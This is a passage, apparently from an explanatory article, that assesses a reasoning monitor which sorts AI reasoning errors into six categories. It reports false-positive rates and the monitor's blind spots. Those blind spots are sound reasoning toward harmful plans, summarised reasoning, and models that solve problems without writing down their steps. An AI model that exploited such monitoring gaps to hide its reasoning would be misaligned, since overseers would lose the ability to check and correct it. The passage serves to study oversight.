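The list helped three of the models a lot and made almost no difference to the fourth. The two prompts differed in more than the list, so some of the benefit may have come from requiring the model to name the type of error. With Gemini-3-Flash, the monitor flagged 2% of correct reasoning on one dataset and 6% on another, so its accuracy did not come from flagging everything.

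This test can't show how the monitor would handle an unlisted error, because every labelled error belonged to one of the six categories. Three annotators examined 2,429 pieces of reasoning and never chose the "other" option. That is good evidence that the list covers the errors in those data, which came from reasoning benchmarks and four known attacks, but weaker evidence that it covers errors in other uses of AI. Wang and colleagues also exclude reasoning that is logically sound but leads to harmful content, so the monitor would have nothing to flag in a competent plan to cause harm.

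The monitor also needs access to the raw reasoning, so it can't be used with services that reveal only a summary. Even with full access, it depends on the model writing down the steps that matter, which is becoming less safe to assume. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

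The monitor might still detect missing steps, because one of its six categories is a conclusion without support. But it could not check whether the unwritten reasoning was sound. Flagging every such answer would stop many correct ones, while ignoring them would miss any error the model had not written down.
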